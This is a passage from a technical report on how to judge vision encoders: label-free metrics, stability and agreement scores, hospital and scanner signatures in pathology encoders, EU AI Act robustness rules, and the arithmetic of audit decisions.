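Ko and colleagues reply that no single score could predict accuracy on every task, because accuracies on different tasks do not correlate with one another. If a score had a correlation of 0.9 with accuracy on each of two tasks, the two accuracies would need a correlation of at least 2 × 0.9² − 1 = 0.62 with each other. A score for general quality must therefore predict accuracy poorly on some tasks. This limits the score's usefulness, since most developers have a particular task in mind.

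The tasks on which encoders differ most also have the most influence on differences in their averages. Much of ViT-L/16's lead over ViT-B/16 in the CLIP paper's average came from the car model and aircraft tasks, and the SynBench score's correlations with these tasks are 0.90 and 0.87. Some of the score's agreement with the average may therefore come from a few such datasets.

To show that SynBench is nevertheless the best general guide, Ko and colleagues ranked the five measures on each task and averaged the ranks. SynBench came first with 2.11 and validation loss came last with 3.68. These averages appear to contain a sign error. They match a calculation that treats a correlation of −0.9 between loss and accuracy as a bad result, although a useful loss should fall as accuracy rises. With the sign corrected, the average ranks over the 27 tasks are nearly tied, at 2.6 for validation loss,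 2.7 for description length and 2.8 for SynBench.

The same problem affects a comparison on datasets with more than 100 classes. SynBench's correlation there is 0.56, and Ko and colleagues name SFDA, at 0.19, as the best alternative. Validation loss predicts accuracy on these datasets better than SynBench does, with a correlation of −0.75.

### Scores from the geometry of representations

To compute a label-free metric, researchers run the encoder on a collection of photographs and measure the shape of the resulting cloud of points. RankMe, one of the best known, estimates how many directions the cloud fills. It starts from the singular values, which measure how far the points extend along each of the cloud's main directions. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and

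RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Suppose a representation has three numbers and the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The sum in the exponent is 1.04 and RankMe is 2.83, close to the maximum of 3, so the points spread across all three directions. With shares of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, RankMe is 1.12, and the points lie almost on a line. This usually means the encoder is discarding differences between images. But a high RankMe doesn't mean the differences are useful. Adding random numbers to an encoder's output would raise its RankMe without making the output describe the images any better.

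Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe the points, even if they lie on a curved surface. Points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one angle locates each of them, while RankMe is 2 because the circle extends equally in two directions. A common estimate uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours:

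intrinsic dimension = 1 / average of ln(r₂/r₁).

In a space with many dimensions, volume grows quickly with distance, so a point's second-nearest neighbour is usually only a little further away than its nearest. The estimated dimension is 10.5 if the second neighbour is 10% further away for every point, and 1.4 if it is twice as far away.

Encoders whose representations have a lower intrinsic dimension tend to be more accurate, perhaps because they have removed variation that doesn't matter for recognising objects. But the dimension can be too low, since an encoder that output only average brightness would have an intrinsic dimension of 1 and recognise almost nothing.

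### A comparison of 260 models

Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, tested seven such metrics on 260 vision models and six main datasets. They measured accuracy with a linear classifier on frozen representations, then computed the rank correlation (ρ) between accuracy and each metric. Besides RankMe and intrinsic dimension, the table includes Self-Cluster, which is near 0 if the representations point evenly in all directions and 1 if they all point the same way. The table lists Self-Cluster results separately for 32 self-supervised models, which learned without class labels, and 209 supervised ones.

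| Dataset | Intrinsic dimension, all models | RankMe, all models | Self-Cluster, self-supervised | Self-Cluster, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | −0.60 | 0.24 | −0.81 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet | −0.63 | 0.22 | −0.73 | −0.11 |
| Food-101 | −0.37 | 0.38 | −0.91 | −0.12 |
| Flowers-102 | −0.76 | 0.09 | −0.89 | −0.02 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | −0.18 | 0.46 | −0.63 | −0.15 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | −0.21 | 0.42 | −0.25 | 0.09 |

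Intrinsic dimension is the most consistent predictor, with a significant correlation in the expected direction on all six datasets. When Arputharaj and colleagues controlled for the number of weights in each model, the correlation remained significant on every dataset except Places-365, so model size alone doesn't explain it.

A correlation of this size is still a weak basis for choosing between two models. If both quantities followed bell curves, the model with the lower intrinsic dimension would be the more accurate of two randomly chosen models about 78% of the time on Flowers-102, 71% on CIFAR-100 and 56% on Places-365, compared with 50% for guessing.

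Every metric's reliability also depended on the kind of model. Self-Cluster was a strong predictor for self-supervised models on five datasets and useless for supervised ones. Many self-supervised methods explicitly spread representations out to prevent collapse, while supervised training does not. Intrinsic dimension predicted performance for self-supervised models on every dataset except EuroSAT, but it was significant on only three of the six datasets for supervised models and only two for ResNets.

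RankMe appears to predict accuracy much better within a single architecture. It had a significant positive correlation with accuracy in 23 of 24 combinations of architecture and dataset, often above 0.8. However, larger models often have longer representations, which can fill more directions and so get higher RankMe scores. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by the length of the representation, only one of the 24 correlations remained significantly positive and eight became significantly negative. Within an architecture, RankMe may therefore mostly reflect model size, which developers can already find in the specifications.

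The way researchers measure accuracy can also create a correlation. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, had a correlation of 0.33 with accuracy on CIFAR-100. When Arputharaj and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with one that copies the label of the nearest training image, the correlation fell to 0.04. They conclude that the metric had mostly reflected the numerical method used to fit the linear classifier. The results for intrinsic dimension hardly changed.

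### Stability when half the numbers are missing

*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) measures whether different parts of a representation consistently show which images are alike. The method randomly splits the representation's dimensions into two halves, uses each half to calculate the distance between every pair of images, and takes the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. The stability score, called Shesha, is the average correlation over 30 splits.

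The stability score measures redundancy between the numbers more than the quality of the information. If half of the numbers describe an object's shape and the other half its colour, the two halves will give different results for which images are alike. Stability is then low, although the full representation describes both properties. If each half contains a copy of the same information, stability is 1.

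In Raju's study of 170 pretrained models from 36 families, high stability often did not coincide with good transfer to new tasks, which Raju estimated with LogME on six datasets. DINOv2 ranked first or second for transfer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Flowers-102 but last or next to last for stability on all three. On EuroSAT, it was among the best for both. Among the other 35 families, the correlation between transfer and stability was 0.21, too weak to distinguish from chance. DINOv3 had much higher average stability than DINOv2 (0.72 against 0.49) but a lower average transfer score.

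DINOv2 has low stability, but the accuracy of linear probes varies little when half of its representation is missing. Raju trained 100 linear probes on random halves of each model's representation and measured how much their accuracy varied. For DINOv2 on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 0.2 percentage points, among the smallest of all model families. Across models with similar LogME scores, higher stability was associated with less variable probe accuracy on five of the six datasets, but LogME was the more consistent predictor.

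The score is even less relevant to a probe that uses the full representation. Raju rotated the axes of a stable representation to line up with its main directions of variation. This left every distance between images unchanged but reduced stability from 0.90 to almost zero. A linear probe can compensate by changing its weights, so its accuracy need not change. Raju recommends the score for analyses that select or remove individual numbers in the representation, such as pruning, and warns against using it as a general measure of quality.

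This kind of stability also does not predict robustness to corrupted images. On heavily corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs, Raju found no clear relationship between a model's stability and how much transfer performance it lost. On CIFAR-10, the more stable models lost slightly more.

### Stability when the image changes

In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how far the representations of four CLIP encoders and two DINOv2 encoders move when images are altered. They tested nine common changes, such as JPEG compression, blurring and added noise, each at five strengths. They scaled every representation to length 1 and found the smallest ball that contained all the resulting vectors. The ball's radius is 0 if the representation never moves and at most 1.

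For two vectors separated by an angle θ, the radius is sin(θ/2). JPEG compression gave an average radius of 0.084 for CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet, equivalent to two vectors about 10 degrees apart. For the DINOv2 encoder of the same size, the radius was 0.038, or about 4 degrees. Under out-of-focus blur, DINOv2 had the larger radius, at 0.146 compared with 0.108 for CLIP. Which encoder is more robust depends on the type of change, so a developer has to test the changes their own images will undergo.

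Model size had no consistent effect either. The larger DINOv2 encoder moved less than the smaller one under every change, while larger CLIP encoders generally moved more than smaller ones.

The next table shows ImageNet accuracy after some of these changes. CLIP classified images by comparing them with written labels, while DINOv2 used a linear classifier, so the columns are not a fair comparison of the encoders.

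| Change to the image | CLIP ViT-L/14 | DINOv2 ViT-g/14 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 86.6% |
| Contrast | 67.3% | 86.4% |
| JPEG compression | 65.1% | 84.6% |
| Frost | 61.4% | 83.6% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% |
| Blur as if through glass | 59.0% | 82.9% |

Images whose representations moved further were more likely to be misclassified, and the relationship was roughly linear. Liu and colleagues fitted a line to half of the images and used it to predict accuracy on the other half with small errors. This helps find vulnerable images, but fitting the line requires labels, and the result applies to one encoder and one task at a time.

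The radius is less suitable for ranking encoders, because an encoder that gave every image the same output would have a perfect radius of 0. Encoders can also differ in how widely they spread photographs, and a shift of 10 degrees matters more when all the photographs lie within a narrow range of angles. Dividing the radius by the typical distance between different photographs would make the comparison fairer, much as the scaled margin does for distances to a decision boundary.

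Developers can also train an encoder so that its representations move less when an image is altered. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 on 20,000 ImageNet photographs to give similar outputs for an image and its JPEG-compressed version. A second objective kept its outputs for unaltered images close to the original model's. After fine-tuning, the representations moved less, and accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. Without the second objective, accuracy on those images fell.

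### Whether encoders agree about an image

An encoder's average quality is a poor guide to whether its representation of a particular image can be trusted. In *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, which extends their 2024 conference paper, Park, Julistiono and colleagues call a representation reliable if classifiers built on it answer accurately for that image across many tasks. They estimate this without using the tasks, by checking whether several encoders agree about the image's neighbours.

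The method compares an image's neighbours across encoders rather than its vectors, because two encoders can give an image completely different vectors and still lead to identical predictions. For example, one representation may be a rotated copy of the other, and a rotation changes the vectors but not which images are close together. Park and colleagues describe a fox that one encoder places near a dog and another places near a cat. Each encoder finds a close neighbour for the fox, so the disagreement shows only when the two are compared.

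Their main experiments use ten encoders trained in the same way from different random seeds. For each test image, every encoder selects the 100 nearest neighbours from 5,000 reference images. The agreement between two encoders is the number of neighbours they share divided by the number of distinct images across their two lists. If they share 50, the agreement is 50/150, or 0.33. An image's neighbourhood consistency is based on this agreement over all pairs of encoders.

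Park and colleagues also proved a link between shared neighbours and consistent predictions. Suppose one reference image lies within a distance ε of the test image in every encoder, and no classifier's output changes more than L times as fast as its input. If the classifiers' predictions for the reference image have a standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation for the test image is at most

√2 × L × ε + σ.

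For instance, with L = 1, ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the limit is 0.24. The theorem limits how much the predictions differ, but not how wrong they are, so ten encoders trained on the same flawed data could all give an image the same wrong neighbours.

Neighbourhood consistency predicted accuracy moderately well. Park and colleagues tested three training methods and two sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured each image's reliability by the error in classifiers' predicted probabilities when distinguishing its class from each of the others. In all 12 combinations, more consistent images tended to have smaller errors. The correlations mean that, of two random images, the more consistent one was also the more reliable 59% to 68% of the time.

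Simpler measures sometimes predicted performance as well as neighbourhood consistency did. With one training method, the distance to the nearest reference image worked slightly better on CIFAR-10, but with another its relationship to performance was mostly reversed. This never happened with neighbourhood consistency in these tests, although the length of the representation vector predicted performance better than it did on one transfer task.

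Training ten encoders takes a lot of compute, so Park and colleagues also describe a version for a single encoder. It adds random noise to the encoder's weights to make slightly different copies, then compares each image's neighbours across the copies. Every image looks reliable with too little noise and unreliable with too much, so they choose the amount that spreads the scores most widely.

Predicting the disagreement between encoders takes less computation than measuring it, because a trained predictor needs only one encoder. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, measured how many of an image's 50 nearest neighbours in one encoder were also among its nearest neighbours in others. They then trained a small network to predict this overlap from the first encoder's representation alone. Using six models, including CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, they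 found that predicted and measured overlap correlated at 0.70 to 0.77 on new ImageNet photographs, so the predictor accounts for roughly half of the variation.

Low overlap between such different encoders doesn't always indicate a fault. Ma and colleagues note that one model may mainly capture what an object is while another mainly captures its structure, and both can be useful. Disagreement among copies of one model, as in Park and colleagues' experiments, is easier to interpret as uncertainty.

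### Choosing an encoder with labelled images

A developer with representative labelled images can simply train a linear probe on each candidate encoder. Label-free metrics would save little computing time, because they also require running every encoder on the images, and the linear classifier that Arputharaj and colleagues used takes about as much calculation as RankMe.

The number of test images determines how small a difference the developer can detect. Suppose there are 1,000 test images, and exactly one of the two encoders' probes is right on 100 of them. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about one percentage point, so a lead of half a point could easily be due to chance. Halving the standard error takes four times as many images.

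The test images should also differ from the training images in the ways the developer expects real images to differ. For medical scans, this could mean holding out all images from one hospital or scanner for testing. If users will upload compressed or blurred photographs, the developer can compress or blur the test images and measure accuracy on them instead of relying on a radius.

The probe should use the same encoder output as the final system. An encoder with an excellent summary vector may have poor patch vectors, as the DINOv3 comparisons showed. Arputharaj and colleagues cite earlier work in which linear probes, nearest-neighbour classifiers and fine-tuning ranked models differently. A developer who plans to fine-tune the encoder should therefore fine-tune at least the best few candidates before choosing one.

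### Choosing without labelled images

If the developer has unlabelled images from the target task, intrinsic dimension is the best-supported label-free metric, mainly for object recognition. Comparisons are safer between models with the same architecture and type of training. For scenes or satellite images, the evidence is too weak to rely on this metric.

Labelling even a few hundred images may be a better use of time. Suppose the developer labels 400 images and cross-validates, repeatedly training a probe on some of them and testing it on the rest. If one encoder's probe is truly three points more accurate and the two probes differ in correctness on 10% of images, the developer would pick the better one about 97% of the time. Choosing by intrinsic dimension identified the better of two models an estimated 56% to 78% of the time, although the accuracy gap in many of those pairs was larger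 or smaller than three points. Training on so few images also favours encoders that learn well from little data, which may not be the best ones once more labels are available.

Neighbourhood consistency can help in choosing which images to label. Images on which encoders disagree are more likely to cause errors, so they are good candidates for an additional test set. They should not replace a random sample, because accuracy on unusually hard images would misrepresent performance in normal use.

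When no images from the task are available, the best guide is usually published accuracy on similar tasks, preferably from several datasets. A near-zero SynBench score is at most a reason to test an encoder further, and a small difference in score is no reason to prefer one encoder over another, especially within a model family.

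## What the tests can support in safety decisions

Ko and colleagues propose their Gaussian test partly as a way to audit encoders. An auditor could run it without knowing what developers will build on the encoder or having medical scans, which privacy rules make hard to share.

Ko and colleagues envision their test being used for auditing, but they name no auditor, regulator or company that has adopted it. Developers of medical encoders have begun to report a robustness benchmark, but that benchmark uses real tissue from hospitals.

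### Hospital signatures in pathology encoders

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of stained tissue, which are increasingly scanned. A pathology encoder turns small patches of these scans into representations. *Why Foundation Models in Pathology Are Failing* (2025) notes that developers overwhelmingly use such encoders frozen, with a linear probe on top, so they can't count on later training to fix a flaw in the encoder.

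Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, which changes the image in ways that have no medical meaning. According to *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), encoders learn these differences because training without labels rewards capturing any structure that recurs in the data. This becomes dangerous when the hospital is correlated with the diagnosis. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, holds tissue from more than 140 institutions, but each of its site codes stands for one institution and one type of cancer. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that the code therefore predicts the disease perfectly. A system that recognises the site could name the cancer without using the cells.

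To measure the problem, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, found the 50 nearest neighbours of each image in an encoder's representation space. Their robustness index, with both counts added up over all images, is

neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same medical centre.

Of ten encoders tested on 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five centres, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, below the 0.84 of its predecessor, Phikon. A linear classifier on Phikon-v2's representations identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

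With De Jong and colleagues' mix of cancers and centres, an ideal encoder would have an index of roughly 4, because about a quarter of neighbours would come from the same centre by chance. They write that the ideal index would approach infinity, but this doesn't account for those chance matches.

The index also counts neighbours that share both the cancer type and the centre, and these can't show which of the two brought the images together. PathoROB, a later benchmark by researchers at BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, and several partners, leaves them out. Its index is

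SO / (SO + OS),

where SO counts neighbours of the same class from another centre, and OS counts neighbours of another class from the same centre. Suppose that of 50 neighbours, 30 match on both, 12 only on class and 8 only on centre. The first index is 42/38, or 1.1, and PathoROB's is 12/20, or 0.6. On the same data, a value of 1 on the first index always corresponds to 0.5 on the second.

PathoROB covers about 100,000 patches, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. BIFOLD reports that all 20 encoders tested had robustness deficits and that the medical centre could be predicted from their representations with 88–98% accuracy. The robustness index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), and tended to be higher for encoders with more training data (correlation 0.69).

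The ranking of encoders seems fairly stable. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* compared 20 encoders on three benchmarks and found rank correlations of about 0.90. A fixed pass mark is harder to defend, because the same encoder can get opposite results on different tests. UNI2-h scored 0.93 on de Jong and colleagues' index, which means the medical centre slightly outweighed the cancer type, but it scored 0.76 on PathoROB, which means biology clearly outweighed the centre.

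### From a signature to a wrong diagnosis

A hospital signature in a model's representations can cause harm only if a classifier uses it. BIFOLD describes a model that had learned to associate one hospital with healthy tissue and then labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal with high confidence. De Jong and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier. When the classifier used Phikon-v2 representations and predicted the wrong cancer type, more than 95% of the closest neighbours responsible for the error came from the same centre as the test image, compared with 20% expected by chance.

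The strongest evidence of an effect on patients' results comes from Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology*. They trained systems on eight frozen encoders to predict survival in colorectal cancer, then tested them on two slides from each of 2,875 patients. A British laboratory stained and scanned one slide, and the other was stained in Norway and scanned on five machines.

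Averaged over pairs of these images, the system classified only about 75% of patients the same way both times when it used the encoder Hibou-L, compared with 82% for Phikon-v2 and between 85% and 91% for the other six encoders. Differences between two slices of a tumour may explain some of the disagreement, but five scans of one slice show identical tissue. Henriksen and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to recognise the scanner, and it was at least 98.6% accurate for every encoder on slides from a different study.

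An ordinary accuracy test can miss changes in predicted risk caused by the scanner. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 encoders on 384 breast cancer slides, each scanned on five devices. The systems' AUC, the probability that a system ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, often stayed stable. Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, changed with the scanner. If one scanner adds ten percentage points to every patient's predicted risk, the ranking and AUC on that scanner stay the same, but a patient who was just below the treatment cutoff is now above it.

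### Would a synthetic test have found the fault?

The Gaussian test almost certainly would not have identified the encoders with a strong hospital signature, because it lowers an encoder's score for losing information, and these encoders retain information they should discard. It may even favour them. The standard version rewards sensitivity to a faint change in overall brightness, and differences in staining and scanning also shift the colour and brightness of a whole image. An encoder could therefore score well for the same reason that it carries a strong hospital signature. This is a prediction from how the test works, and it would be easy to check by scoring the 20 PathoROB encoders.

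A factorial audit has a better chance, because it can hold the tissue fixed and vary the stain or scanner. The PLISM dataset provides a physical version of one, with 46 types of human tissue prepared with 13 staining protocols and scanned on seven machines, in all 91 combinations. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* used it to test whether an encoder can find the same piece of tissue among 256 candidates after the scanner or the stain changes. The table compares the results with the PathoROB index for the unmodified encoders. It also gives the index after further training to correct the fault.

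| Encoder | PathoROB index | Match across scanners | Match across stains | PathoROB index after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 86% | 70% | 0.84 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.60 | 87% | 68% | 0.89 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 94% | 76% | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 75% | 56% | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80 | 98% | 83% | 0.91 |
| Virchow | 0.82 | 76% | 60% | 0.89 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 85% | 70% | 0.91 |

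The controlled test shows that stains and scanners affect every encoder, but it poorly predicts which encoders have the worst hospital signatures. Across the seven encoders, the rank correlation between the PathoROB index and matching is about −0.3 for scanners and close to zero for stains. Virchow, for example, is second best on the index but second worst at matching across scanners. Seven encoders are too few to establish that the two tests are unrelated. The tests also measure different things, since matching requires an encoder to tell apart 256 pieces of tissue, many of which may look alike.

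Some sources of the signature are also hard to simulate. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists surgical technique and laboratory protocols among them, alongside stains and scanners. No test of the encoder alone can show whether hospital and diagnosis are linked in the data a developer later uses to train a classifier.

Scores computed from representations have missed scanner effects. In *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, Aubreville (2021) trained networks to find dividing cells in breast cancer slides. The average F1 score was 0.683 when training and test images came from the same scanner and 0.325 when the training images came from one other scanner. A standard measure of the distance between the two sets of images did not reflect this drop.

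### Repairing a system after a failed test

An encoder that fails a test may still be usable. Henriksen and colleagues left all eight encoders unchanged and added two penalties when training the systems built on them. One penalty applies when scans of the same tissue from different machines have different internal representations, and the other applies when they lead to different final scores. Agreement between a patient's images rose above 93% for six of the eight encoders.

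In a second task, predicting whether early colorectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, the penalties raised the AUC of systems built on Virchow2 from 0.63 to 0.73 and their agreement from 80% to 97%. Hibou-L had the lowest accuracy and consistency on survival but the highest accuracy on this task, so a hospital that rejected it because of its survival results would have excluded the most accurate model for predicting lymph node spread.

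The penalties need careful tuning. Very heavy penalties made predictions more consistent but less accurate, and the best weight varied widely between encoders and tasks. A developer also needs scans of the same slides from several machines.

The other approach is to repair the encoder itself. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* added trainable weights amounting to less than 5% of the encoder's total and trained them on PLISM to give matching representations to the same tissue under different conditions. The PathoROB index rose for all seven encoders, as the table shows, and so did the average AUC on 38 cancer classification tasks.

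However, the researchers used the PathoROB index to choose which version of each repaired encoder to keep, so its final value is somewhat inflated. The repair also worsened calibration for several encoders. Thiringer and colleagues found scanner problems in calibration that did not show up in AUC, so a safety team would need to check both.

Developers are adopting PathoROB for their own comparisons. BIFOLD reports that Aignostics, which helped create the benchmark, used it to demonstrate the robustness of its encoder Atlas 2, released in January 2026, and that the developers of GenBio-PathFM publish their scores on it. As more developers tune encoders to do well on PathoROB, a high index will become weaker evidence of robustness, and auditors will need slides from hospitals outside the benchmark.

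### Transfer limits in prostate imaging

An encoder can perform worse than expected in medicine because of hospital signatures or because its training does not suit the task. In *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two encoders trained on prostate scans. ProFound learned by filling in hidden parts of about 5,000 MRI examinations. ProViCNet, which builds on DINOv2, learned to distinguish patches of tissue in scans from 4,401 patients, with biopsy-confirmed lesions as a guide.

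The five tasks were grading the suspicion of cancer, outlining lesions, sharpening low-resolution scans, correcting distortion and converting one type of scan into another. According to Huang and colleagues, ProFound's largest gains over specialised networks were on correcting distortion (20.7%) and sharpening (15.9%), which resemble its original training. Pretraining hardly helped with grading. ProFound scored 0.634 and the same network trained from scratch scored 0.620, a difference of at most two of the 148 test patients.

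Huang and colleagues explain the pattern by alignment, which they measure as the distance between an encoder's features before and after fine-tuning. Tasks that needed less change showed larger gains, with correlations stronger than −0.8 for each encoder. The idea is plausible, but the evidence has problems:

- Each correlation covers only five tasks.
- The paper gives ProFound a gain of 21.23% on grading and 8.99% on outlining lesions, and gives ProViCNet the same two figures with the tasks swapped. It also calls ProFound's 21.23% limited, although that is higher than the gains it describes as ProFound's largest. At least some of these figures are probably misprints.
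- The paper describes ProFound's encoder as frozen during fine-tuning. Its features should then not have changed at all, yet the reported distances go up to 0.80.

Even if the relationship holds, a buyer can't use it to choose an encoder in advance, because the distance is known only after fine-tuning. The results for ProFound suggest that an encoder can suit image repair but not grading, and a data-free test can't reveal this because it uses no information about the task.

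### What European rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, they should also be resilient to errors, inconsistencies and faults. Measures against attacks should cover adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause a mistake. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it.

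Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for measuring accuracy and robustness (paragraph 2, *Article 15*, artificialintelligenceact.eu), but it doesn't prescribe a particular test. A synthetic test could in principle become one of these benchmarks.

These requirements do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026). According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI embedded in products that other EU laws already regulate.

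Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. If a provider follows an official harmonised standard, its system is presumed to comply with the requirements that the standard covers. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management, and the others were still in development. A good score on SynBench or PathoROB does not give a system this presumption of compliance.

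Article 15 applies to the finished system, so it covers an encoder only as part of one. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) analyses Article 15 alongside the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. The robustness duties in those rules apply to models that pose systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models, and a specialised pathology encoder is unlikely to qualify. The company that sells a diagnostic system must therefore produce the evidence, even if another company trained the encoder.

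Henriksen and colleagues' results support this focus on the finished system, because the same frozen encoder produced consistent or inconsistent predictions depending on how they trained the rest of the system. But this focus means that every company using a flawed encoder has to discover the flaw separately. A shared public test of the encoder could save much of that work, though the finished system would still need its own test.

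European aviation guidance covers the machine-learning component in more detail. In a non-binding 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which the component will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and verify that the trained model is stable and robust under them. This check would include an encoder inside the component, but only under the stated conditions, so a general score would not be enough.

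### What a pass or a fail should change

A simple calculation shows how much a test result should change an auditor's mind. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that 20% of encoders have a defect that matters for the intended use. A test catches 70% of the defective encoders but also fails 30% of the sound ones. Among 1,000 encoders, the results would be:

| | Defective | Sound | Total | Share defective |
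|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 140 | 240 | 380 | 37% |
| Pass | 60 | 560 | 620 | 10% |
| All | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |

The test is useful for screening. If an auditor has time to examine only 380 encoders closely, choosing the ones that failed would include 140 of the 200 defective ones, while a random choice would include about 76. But failing the test does not prove that an encoder is defective, since 63% of the encoders that fail are sound.

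Passing the test halves the risk that an encoder is defective from 20% to 10%, which is still far too high to clear a diagnostic system. To lower that risk to 1% with the same rate of false alarms, the test would have to catch about 97% of defective encoders. Passing a second test of the same quality would lower the risk to 4.4% if the two tests' errors were independent. If both tests missed the same defects, the second would add nothing. Two versions of a Gaussian test, for example, could easily both miss hospital signatures.

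Whether the test result should affect the decision depends on how much harm a defective encoder would do. Suppose a thorough study on real images would reliably find the defect. The study is worth doing if the probability of a defect is higher than the study's cost as a fraction of that harm. If the study costs 15% of the harm, the auditor should do it after a fail, when the probability of a defect is 37%, and can skip it after a pass, when the probability is 10%. If it costs 2%, the study is worth doing either way, so the cheap test is useful at most for choosing which encoder to study first. A missed cancer does so much harm that medical uses will often resemble the second case.

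The chance that an encoder has the defect despite passing also depends heavily on how common the defect is. If 90% of encoders had it, that chance would be 79% for the same test. For hospital signatures, 90% may be closer to the true rate than 20%, because PathoROB found deficits in all 20 encoders.

The real detection and false-alarm rates of synthetic tests are unknown, and they can't be read from the correlations with average accuracy, which come from a handful of encoders. To estimate them, researchers could take encoders with and without a known fault, such as the original and repaired versions of the seven pathology encoders, and count how many in each group fail the test. Until then, an auditor can use a fail as a reason to investigate, but has no basis for skipping tests on real images after a pass. A test of a pathology system should hold out whole hospitals, use scans of the same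 slides from several machines, and check calibration separately for each machine.
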